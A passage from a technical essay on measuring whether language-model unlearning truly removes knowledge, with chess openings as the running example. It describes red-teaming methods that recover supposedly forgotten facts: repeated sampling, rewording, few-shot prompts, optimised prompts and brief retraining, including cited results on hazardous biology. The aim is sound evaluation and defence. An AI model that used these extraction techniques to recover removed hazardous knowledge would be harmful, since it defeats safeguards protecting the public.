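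Forgetting also spreads to some abilities more than others. After unlearning exact passages with UNDIAL, the models lost most of their ability to recite works that weren't targeted, but their accuracy on factual questions about the contents of those works fell by only 2.6 percentage points. A developer who measured only recitation would have greatly overestimated how much the models had forgotten of those facts.

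The unlearning objective alone can't explain the conflict, because Pal and colleagues found that small subsets worked with both negative preference optimization and representation misdirection. The objective could still explain part of the conflict, since Kim and colleagues measured spillover only for gradient ascent.

### Tests that cannot see rare variants

The third possibility is that rare variants survived in the WMDP experiments and nobody noticed. Suppose the model still answers a small share *s* of the questions perfectly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy will be

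accuracy = 25% + 75% × *s*

A model that completely forgot 96% of the material and kept the other 4% intact would score 28.0%, exactly the score after unlearning from a random 5% of the biosecurity data. That score could therefore mean either that this happened or that the model forgot nearly everything. Scores also varied between random subsets, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, enough to hide another 2% or so of the questions.

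A test with no questions about rare variants cannot show whether the model has forgotten them. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how easy the benchmarks are, and call for richer evaluation.

All three explanations probably contribute. The WMDP results are good evidence that unlearning can disable a whole subject with little data, especially when the retain set contains nothing similar, but poor evidence that a particular rare item has gone. The TOFU results show that omitted facts can survive almost untouched, though in a setting that seems to favour survival. Chess openings have some features of both cases, since they share a vocabulary but each is a separate sequence of moves with its own name. A developer can't reliably predict whether forgetting will spread to omitted variants, and so should measure it.

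### A hold-out test

A developer can do this by deliberately omitting some known variants from a trial forget set:

1. **List what the model knows.** Start with the reference-work openings that the original model described correctly in the earlier coverage check.
2. **Sort them by rarity.** For example, use separate groups for openings that appeared many times in the sample, openings that appeared once or twice, and openings that never appeared.
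3. **Hold some out.** Choose openings at random from each of the groups that appeared, and delete every passage that mentions them from both the forget set and the retain set. Openings that never appeared are already missing from the forget set, so the developer only has to check the retain set.
4. **Unlearn** with the same method and settings as in the planned final run.
5. **Test again.** Ask about the held-out openings, the openings in the forget set and an unrelated subject, such as the rules of card games.

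A group's retention rate is the share of its variants that the model can still produce. The unrelated subject serves as a control, like the other authors in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and shows how much of the loss is general damage.

The test needs to hold out rare groups such as the Sodium Attack, which has no related openings in the data. A test that held out only the Najdorf Variation might find a low retention rate because the forget set has many passages about the Sicilian, its parent opening.

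The questions need as much care as the split. Peleg and colleagues ask about each fact directly, in reverse, and indirectly (without naming the topic). They use one language model to write the training questions and another to write the test questions, so that a model cannot pass by learning the style of the training questions. They count a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions elicits it. For openings, an indirect question could show a position without naming anything.

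A model may also infer a forgotten fact from related facts it has kept. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) rates each chain of such facts by the one the model is least confident about, since the chain fails without it. To check whether unlearning damages other knowledge, the paper also samples thirty nearby facts outside these chains.

With sixty rare openings held out and a retention rate of 90%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. This margin covers only variation from the choice of openings, so the developer should repeat the test with a different random split to see how much the training itself varies. Afterwards, the developer returns the held-out openings to the forget set for the final run.

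The rate for openings that nobody has found will still be a guess. They may have even less in common with the forget set, which would make the model more likely to retain them. But the model may also have learned them less well, which could make them easier to forget. If retention rises steadily from common openings to those that never appeared in the sample, it is probably higher still for openings missing from the reference work.

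### Combining coverage and retention

The retention rates make it possible to connect the sampling estimates to what users can still get from the model. Let q(unseen) be the share of requests about the target concept that concern variants missing from the forget set, and q(seen) the share that concern variants in it. Then

leftover share = q(unseen) × retention rate of unseen variants + q(seen) × retention rate of seen variants

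The leftover share is the proportion of these requests that the unlearned model can still answer. Suppose q(unseen) is 12%, the upper bound from the earlier example in which users asked about unseen openings up to twenty times as often as the sampler named them. Suppose also that the hold-out test gives retention rates of 0.9 for unseen openings and 0.05 for seen ones. The leftover share is then

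0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.108 + 0.044 = 15.2%

Unseen openings account for only 12% of requests but about 71% of what is left.

Because the two request shares add up to 1, the formula can also be written as

leftover share = seen rate + q(unseen) × (unseen rate − seen rate)

Coverage matters only when the two rates in the last bracket differ. If spillover is complete, the rates are equal, so the bracket is zero and the leftover share is 5% no matter how many openings the forget set lacks. The next table keeps the seen rate at 0.05 and changes the other two numbers.

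| Requests about unseen openings | Retention rate of unseen openings | Leftover share | Part due to unseen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.9 | 15.2% | 71% |
| 12% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 45% |
| 12% | 0.05 | 5.0% | 12% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 7.6% | 36% |
| 0.6% | 0.9 | 5.5% | 10% |

The bottom row uses the missing mass itself, which assumes that users ask about openings exactly as often as the sampler produces them. Under that assumption, incomplete coverage hardly matters, even with a retention rate of 0.9. The developer therefore needs a reasonable idea of what users ask before deciding that the gaps are serious.

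The formula also helps decide what to improve. In the first row, halving q(unseen) by finding more openings would reduce the leftover share from 15.2% to 10.1%. Training harder until the seen rate fell from 0.05 to 0.025 would reduce it only to 13.0%, and might do more damage to the rest of the model. In the bottom row, harder training would help far more.

Both retention rates should weight each variant by how often users ask about it, because retaining one popular opening can matter more than retaining fifty that nobody asks about. The rates also depend on how people ask. The hold-out questions are fairly ordinary, and red-teaming may recover openings that the model seemed to have forgotten.

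## Comparing the estimate with what red-teaming recovers

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce something it should not. If they get an unlearned model to explain the Sodium Attack, they have found leftover capability. To fix it, the developer also needs to know why unlearning did not remove it.

### Sorting what comes back

The developer works out which variant each recovered item belongs to, using the same merging rules as for the forget set, and then checks whether the forget set contained that variant. If it did, the erasure was shallow: training stopped the model from giving the answer but didn't remove the information. If it didn't, the forget set has a coverage gap. More sampling may close a coverage gap, but shallow erasure needs a different training method.

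A variant counts as listed even if the red-teamer asks about it in a different form from the one in the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that developers usually train a model to forget knowledge in one form, and that the same knowledge stays largely intact in other forms. If the forget set describes the Sicilian in prose and a red-teamer recovers it with a multiple-choice question, the cause is shallow erasure rather than an omission from the forget set. The developer should also check that the original model knew the item. If it didn't, the answer was probably a guess or came from the red-teamer's own prompt.

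An unlisted opening that red-teaming recovers also needs to be tested with an ordinary question. If unlearning never affected the opening, the model will still explain it. If the opening comes back only under attack, spillover from unlearning the listed openings hid it without removing it. Adding it to the forget set may not help much, since listed openings may come back under attack too.

| | Model answers ordinary questions about it | Model answers only under attack |
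|---|---|---|
| Listed variant | Training was too weak | Erasure was shallow |
| Unlisted variant | Coverage gap | Coverage gap, hidden by shallow spillover |

In the earlier example, 12% of requests concerned unlisted openings, and the model retained 90% of those and 5% of the listed ones. A red team that makes 1,000 requests in the same proportions should recover an unlisted opening 108 times and a listed one 44 times. Unlisted openings would then make up about 71% of recoveries.

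If unlisted openings account for only 25% of the red team's recoveries, the natural explanation is that shallow erasure is the larger problem. If the red team still gets 108 unlisted recoveries, it must also get 324 listed ones, so 37% of listed openings come back under its methods, compared with 5% under ordinary questions. Finding every missing opening would then remove at most a quarter of the recoveries.

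But the team may have asked about few unlisted openings. If only 1.8% of its requests concerned them and the retention rates were as expected, it would get about 16 unlisted recoveries and 49 listed ones, so the unlisted share would also be 25%. The two explanations give different total recoveries, 432 and 65, but the team can only tell them apart if it records its failed attempts as well as its successes.

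The 71% also depends on what the red team asks. If it asks once about each of 700 openings, half of them listed, the same retention rates give 95%. The developer should therefore recalculate the prediction using the red team's mix of requests.

### Asking again and asking differently

The simplest attack is to ask the same question many times. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a forgotten answer on each attempt, there is a 72% chance that it will do so at least once in 128 attempts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on several benchmarks by sampling 200 answers to each question. If *c* of the *n* answers reveal the fact, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts does so is

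leak rate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The table gives the average over questions about the invented authors in TOFU, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. In the last column, 0% matches a model trained without the facts and 100% matches the original model.

| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Knowledge left at 128, after correcting for guesses |
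|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 26.1% | 83.5% | 81% |
| Negative preference optimization | 20.6% | 74.5% | 47% |

The rise from 20.6% to 74.5% looks alarming, but a model that never saw the facts reaches 62.2%, presumably because 128 guesses at an author's genre or birthplace will often include the right one. To correct for this, the last column uses

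knowledge left = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained)

For negative preference optimization, this gives 31% after one attempt and 47% after 128. Repeated sampling reveals more, but much less than the raw figures suggest. In another example, the question was which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route. Several unlearned models gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts, but so did the model trained without the article.

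Truncating the sampling distribution can hide leaks. When Reisizadeh and colleagues used top-p sampling at 20%, TOFU leaks barely increased with more attempts, even at a temperature of 1. A model can also leak nothing because its output is gibberish, as happened with free-form answers on hazardous biology from a model unlearned with negative preference optimization.

The team then built a method that repeatedly samples the unlearned model and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. On TOFU, this cut the leak rate at 128 attempts to 4.1%. A model that never learned the facts scores 62.2%, so the unlearned model seems to have learned to avoid the right answers even as guesses. The test questions covered only listed facts, so the study measures shallow erasure and cannot detect coverage gaps.

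How much red-teamers recover also depends on how they query the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising important words in the prompt recovered about twice as much as repeated sampling did, even though the model always gave its most likely answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. Recovering little with one method is therefore weak evidence that little remains.

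In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) found that rewording questions or adding a few worked examples could raise unlearned models' scores on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. They used WMDP, whose test questions are separate from its forget texts. Unless someone checks which answers those texts contained, the result doesn't show whether the recovered facts were listed in them or were unlisted facts hidden by spillover.

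### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Doshi and Cooper Stickland also found that training an unlearned model on unrelated data almost completely restored its original performance. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe a similar result from 2024. Representation misdirection lowered a model's score on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. Five harmless texts could hardly have taught the model hundreds of answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

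Retraining on related material is a stronger attack, but it can teach the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this:

1. Choose facts that cannot be guessed from each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
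4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157).

If the information has really gone, retraining on the first group should not bring back the second. Deeb and Roger applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after three kinds of unlearning, with settings that kept the loss of other knowledge to 5% or less. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

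For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

Some of the 88% recovery rate comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had forgotten everything and scored 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 31%. Correcting for guessing in that example lowers the 88% to about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

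This is the strongest evidence that shallow erasure can be the main problem. Every test fact was in the group the model had to unlearn, so there was no coverage gap, yet most of the accuracy came back. A developer using these methods could collect every chess opening and still leave most of them recoverable.

Deeb and Roger also ran two controls. In the first, they trained a model on the birthdays of invented people. The dates were random, so knowing some could not help with the others, and a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. In the second, they hid birthdays in a model by teaching them to the first half of its layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so retraining can detect hidden knowledge. But it cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because a method might hide each fact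 in a different way.

With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for birthdays was below 35%, close to chance. Facts added in a short extra round of training therefore seem easier to remove than facts learned in the original training. Facts about TOFU's fictitious authors are also added this way, so tests on TOFU may overstate how deeply these methods would erase knowledge of chess or biology.

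*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) suggests why training on some facts might restore others. It describes two processes when a model learns new facts: a loss of access shared by all the old facts, and a slower erosion of each one. Reversing the shared loss would restore access to many facts at once. The paper studies ordinary training and only one pretrained model, so for unlearning this explanation is plausible but untested. It also cites studies of small neural networks, the earliest from the 1980s, in which training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

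### Retraining can mislead

Feng and colleagues show that the facts used for training and testing must be independent. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious writers in TOFU and trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on up to 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so the answers could not have been in its original training data. Its accuracy on the rest still rose significantly, because the questions contain patterns that help with guessing. Without a control, a tester would have mistaken this increase for recovered knowledge.

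Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about prompts optimised by a program. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and giving the right answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers. This doesn't show that the prompts in earlier attacks contained them, since those attacks optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions. In their own demonstration, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a model on the test answers and optimised a prompt on that copy. The prompt then raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

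Retraining can also repair general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that gradient ascent had severely damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy on the target subject by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26.3% to 54.5%. Much of the apparent recovery probably came from the model regaining its general ability to answer questions.

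Recovery also depends on the retraining text. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the text had the same format as the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. If a developer retrains on chess questions and uses encyclopedia articles as the unrelated comparison, any difference in recovery could be due to the format, so the comparison text should have the same form and a different subject.

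*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's design to compare newer methods. It compares versions of the models that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining, because a model that has forgotten less has less to regain, and its small rise in accuracy after retraining can be mistaken for deep erasure.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, examined 398 models that had unlearned authors from the TOFU benchmark with one of eight methods. For questions where a model did not name the author, the study checked whether the name still appeared among the strongest candidate words in the model's middle layers. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model trained without those authors, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

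Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the never-trained model the same retraining and subtracted its gains. Models with more internal traces recovered faster and more fully, but the traces did not predict which facts would return. Training models directly to hide the traces lowered the internal score but increased recovery after retraining. A developer could use such a score to compare whole models, but not to determine which facts can still be recovered.

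Every forgotten author was in the forget set, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments. The retraining studies therefore measure how far facts in the forget set return. Nobody has applied their controls to facts that sampling missed.

### Slightly altered inputs

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested whether image classifiers recognised forgotten images after changes too small for people to notice. They compared the unlearned model with one retrained without those images. This comparison controls for guessing, because a classifier can often recognise a photograph of a dog it wasn't trained on. They call it residual knowledge when the unlearned model recognises the altered versions more often than the retrained one does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, over 7% of the forgotten images showed it.

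Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement between the two models is inevitable when inputs have many dimensions. This result is less worrying than it sounds because it covers any disagreement, including cases where the retrained model is right and the unlearned one is wrong, and because it assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

The altered images were all versions of listed ones, so this is also evidence of shallow erasure. The closest equivalent for language models is probably rewording a question, but the 7% doesn't measure how often that would work.

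### Red-teaming is also a sample

A red team tries a limited number of requests, and its members think of some openings more readily than others. Someone who has never heard of the Sodium Attack won't ask about it and may not recognise it in an answer. The red team will therefore often miss the same variants that the original sampler missed, which makes coverage look better than it is.

Listed variants are much easier to test than unlisted ones because the developer has the list, so the team can try every item or a random sample and calculate the share it recovers. No complete list of unlisted variants exists to sample from. A team that works through the forget set will report mostly listed recoveries even if the set has large gaps.

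Common ways of scoring red-teaming do not address this. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures, none of which estimates what the program missed. They include how quickly a program finds distinct weaknesses and how many of six threat categories it reaches. A program that found one weakness in each category would get the maximum coverage score, however many others remained.

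The richness estimators can help here. Software engineers already use the overlap between independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program contains, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note. Suppose twenty red-teamers work separately and find 80 unlisted openings between them, of which 30 were found by only one person and 15 by exactly two. The Chao2 formula gives

80 + 30² / (2 × 15) = 110

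so at least thirty more are probably within reach of similar testers using similar methods.

The estimate is valid only if the testers work independently. If one of them shares a trick, the others will find the same openings and the estimate will be too low. A tester may also recover fifty openings at once with a single trick, so the method counts how many testers found an opening, not how many times it appeared. The records must also keep duplicates, so the programme should not pay only for new findings.

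The red team's total cannot directly confirm or refute the earlier estimate for the sampler, which suggested that at least 84 to 90 chess openings were missing. A team that finds 150 may have reached openings the sampler could never produce, and a team that finds 20 may not have looked hard enough. The share of the team's requests that succeed is a better basis for comparison, provided the developer knows how the team chose those requests.

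### Forecasting the most effective prompt

Richness estimates count variants, but a developer may also want to know how likely the model is to give one particular answer when many more people try to elicit it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the most effective prompts in a small test.

Each prompt has some probability *p* of producing the unwanted answer, even if it fails the first time. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

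score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest score among *n* prompts often rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting the model to describe a forgotten opening, and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). On a straight line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a chance of 1 in 460, and the best of 100,000 about −1.8, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts might never have produced the answer, but under this forecast wider use probably would.

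Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

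The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures. It also needs a known answer whose probability the tester can measure, so a developer could use it to forecast whether the Sicilian will come back, but not to discover that the Sodium Attack was missing from the forget set. Jones and colleagues tested ordinary models, but the same calculation should work on unlearned ones. Running it on known openings inside and outside the forget set would show whether wider use makes one group much easier to recover.

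### What the tests can detect

The comparison also assumes that a tester can tell when a model has unlearned a variant. Luo, Yin and colleagues show how this can fail in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026). They use "coverage" to mean the range of deletion requests a method can fulfil, rather than how much of a concept the forget set contains, but several of their results apply to both.

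They first trained 502 image models, including some that were each retrained with one chosen image left out. The deletion was certain in those cases, but a standard test often missed it. For 7.8% of the images in one experiment, the test detected the deletion only when it used more of the model's internal activity than the final classifying layer normally uses. Each image had only one retrained model, so chance may explain some of these cases. Still, a test that finds no change after unlearning may be missing a change in activity it doesn't measure.

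They then used a simpler task, in which a model learns a set of colour–shape pairs, such as a red circle, and has to forget one of them. A method succeeds on a pair if a test detects that pair's deletion at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the model has to forget any other pair instead. Retraining from scratch succeeded on every pair. Among the approximate methods, the best average success rate was 98% with 16 pairs, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256.

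Those low figures partly reflect short training. Most of the approximate methods had 80 training steps, while retraining had 800. When Luo and colleagues tried other training lengths, five of 28 set-ups succeeded on all 256 pairs, and all five used 800 steps.

Their results on how to record the data are more useful here. Counting colours and shapes separately in the model's output could not reliably identify a single deleted pair, but counting the pairs identified all 256. Similarly, a developer who records only that 20% of recoveries were rare openings and 30% were unlisted can't tell how many were both. The records need one row per opening, showing its rarity, whether it was listed and what each attack recovered.

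Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on tests that rely on a few summary scores. Suppose a tester combines measurements linearly into one score for each of *n* variants, and each score should respond to the deletion of any other variant at most ρ times as strongly as to its own. The number of independent measurements must then be at least

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 400 openings and a limit of 10%, that means at least 81 measurements. Ten benchmark scores would not be enough, however the developer combined them.

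The most relevant result concerns partial deletion. For every possible request to delete two of 16 records, Luo and colleagues looked for a score that responds strongly when both records are gone and at most a quarter as strongly otherwise. Such a score existed for all 120 requests when the comparison cases left both records in place, but for none once they added cases with only one of the two gone. A test can therefore seem to confirm complete deletion because nobody checked how it responds to partial deletion. For unlearning, the important comparison is with a model whose forget set was missing some variants.

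Confirming the result for each item separately also takes many trials. In another simulation, the observed rates for all 256 pairs met the 90% and 5% limits after 512 trials. When the team required confidence limits that held for every pair at once, none of the pairs passed with 512 trials, about 70% passed with 2,048, and all passed with 4,096, although the true rates had not changed. Estimating the average recovery rate for a group of openings is usually more practical than certifying each one.

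### An experiment that would make the comparison

Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, in which researchers estimate what a self-generated forget set lacks, unlearn from it, red-team the model, and sort the recovered variants by whether the forget set listed them. Kim and colleagues came closest in their study of invented authors, because they knew exactly which learned facts they had left out of the forget set. But they chose the omissions themselves instead of letting a sampler miss them, and they measured what remained with ordinary questions. Deeb and Roger used a strong attack but left nothing out of the forget set.

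An experiment could combine the two designs. Chess openings would suit it, since they are harmless, have published lists and vary greatly in fame.

1. **Train two small models from scratch**, one on text that includes chess openings and one on the same text without them. The second is the control for guessing and reteaching. This costs more than adding facts to an existing model, but avoids the problem that added facts are easier to remove.
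2. **List what the first model knows** by asking about every opening in a reference work, directly and in reverse.
3. **Sample forget sets of different sizes** with a fixed prompt and settings, for example from 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws. Estimate the missing mass and the number of unseen openings for each.
4. **Add two comparison sets.** One contains every known opening, so any recovery must be due to shallow erasure. The other omits half of the openings at random within each level of rarity. Without the random omissions, unlisted openings would nearly all be rare, and the two effects would be impossible to separate.
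5. **Unlearn from each set**, using the same method and choosing versions with similar accuracy on listed openings and similar general ability.
6. **Write down the predictions.** Use a small hold-out test to estimate the retention rates, then calculate the expected share of unlisted recoveries before any red-teaming begins.
7. **Red-team the models** in stages, starting with ordinary questions and moving on to repeated sampling, rewording and brief retraining. The testers should not know what was in each forget set, and should log every attempt.
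8. **Sort the recoveries.** Someone who doesn't know which openings were listed should match each answer to an opening. The researchers can then add that information and subtract what the control model achieved.

The retraining stage needs its own split of the listed openings. The researchers would retrain each unlearned model on half of them, then test it on the other half and on the unlisted openings. If unlisted openings that seemed forgotten return as often as the listed ones, spillover had only hidden them. If they stay forgotten while the listed ones return, adding them to the forget set could be counterproductive, though that result would be surprising.

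Several forget sets are necessary because a single match between prediction and result could be luck. In the running example, where the sample of 10,000 has a missing mass of 0.6%, red-teamers should recover unlisted openings about 108 times in 1,000 requests. If the larger sample reduces the missing mass to 0.06% and nothing else changes, that count should fall to about 11. If it falls much less, this probably means that the testers ask about the remaining openings far more often than the sampler names them, and that the missing mass is a poor guide to leftover capability.

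A moderately sized experiment would be enough. With 200 listed and 200 unlisted openings and recovery rates of 37% and 90%, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.
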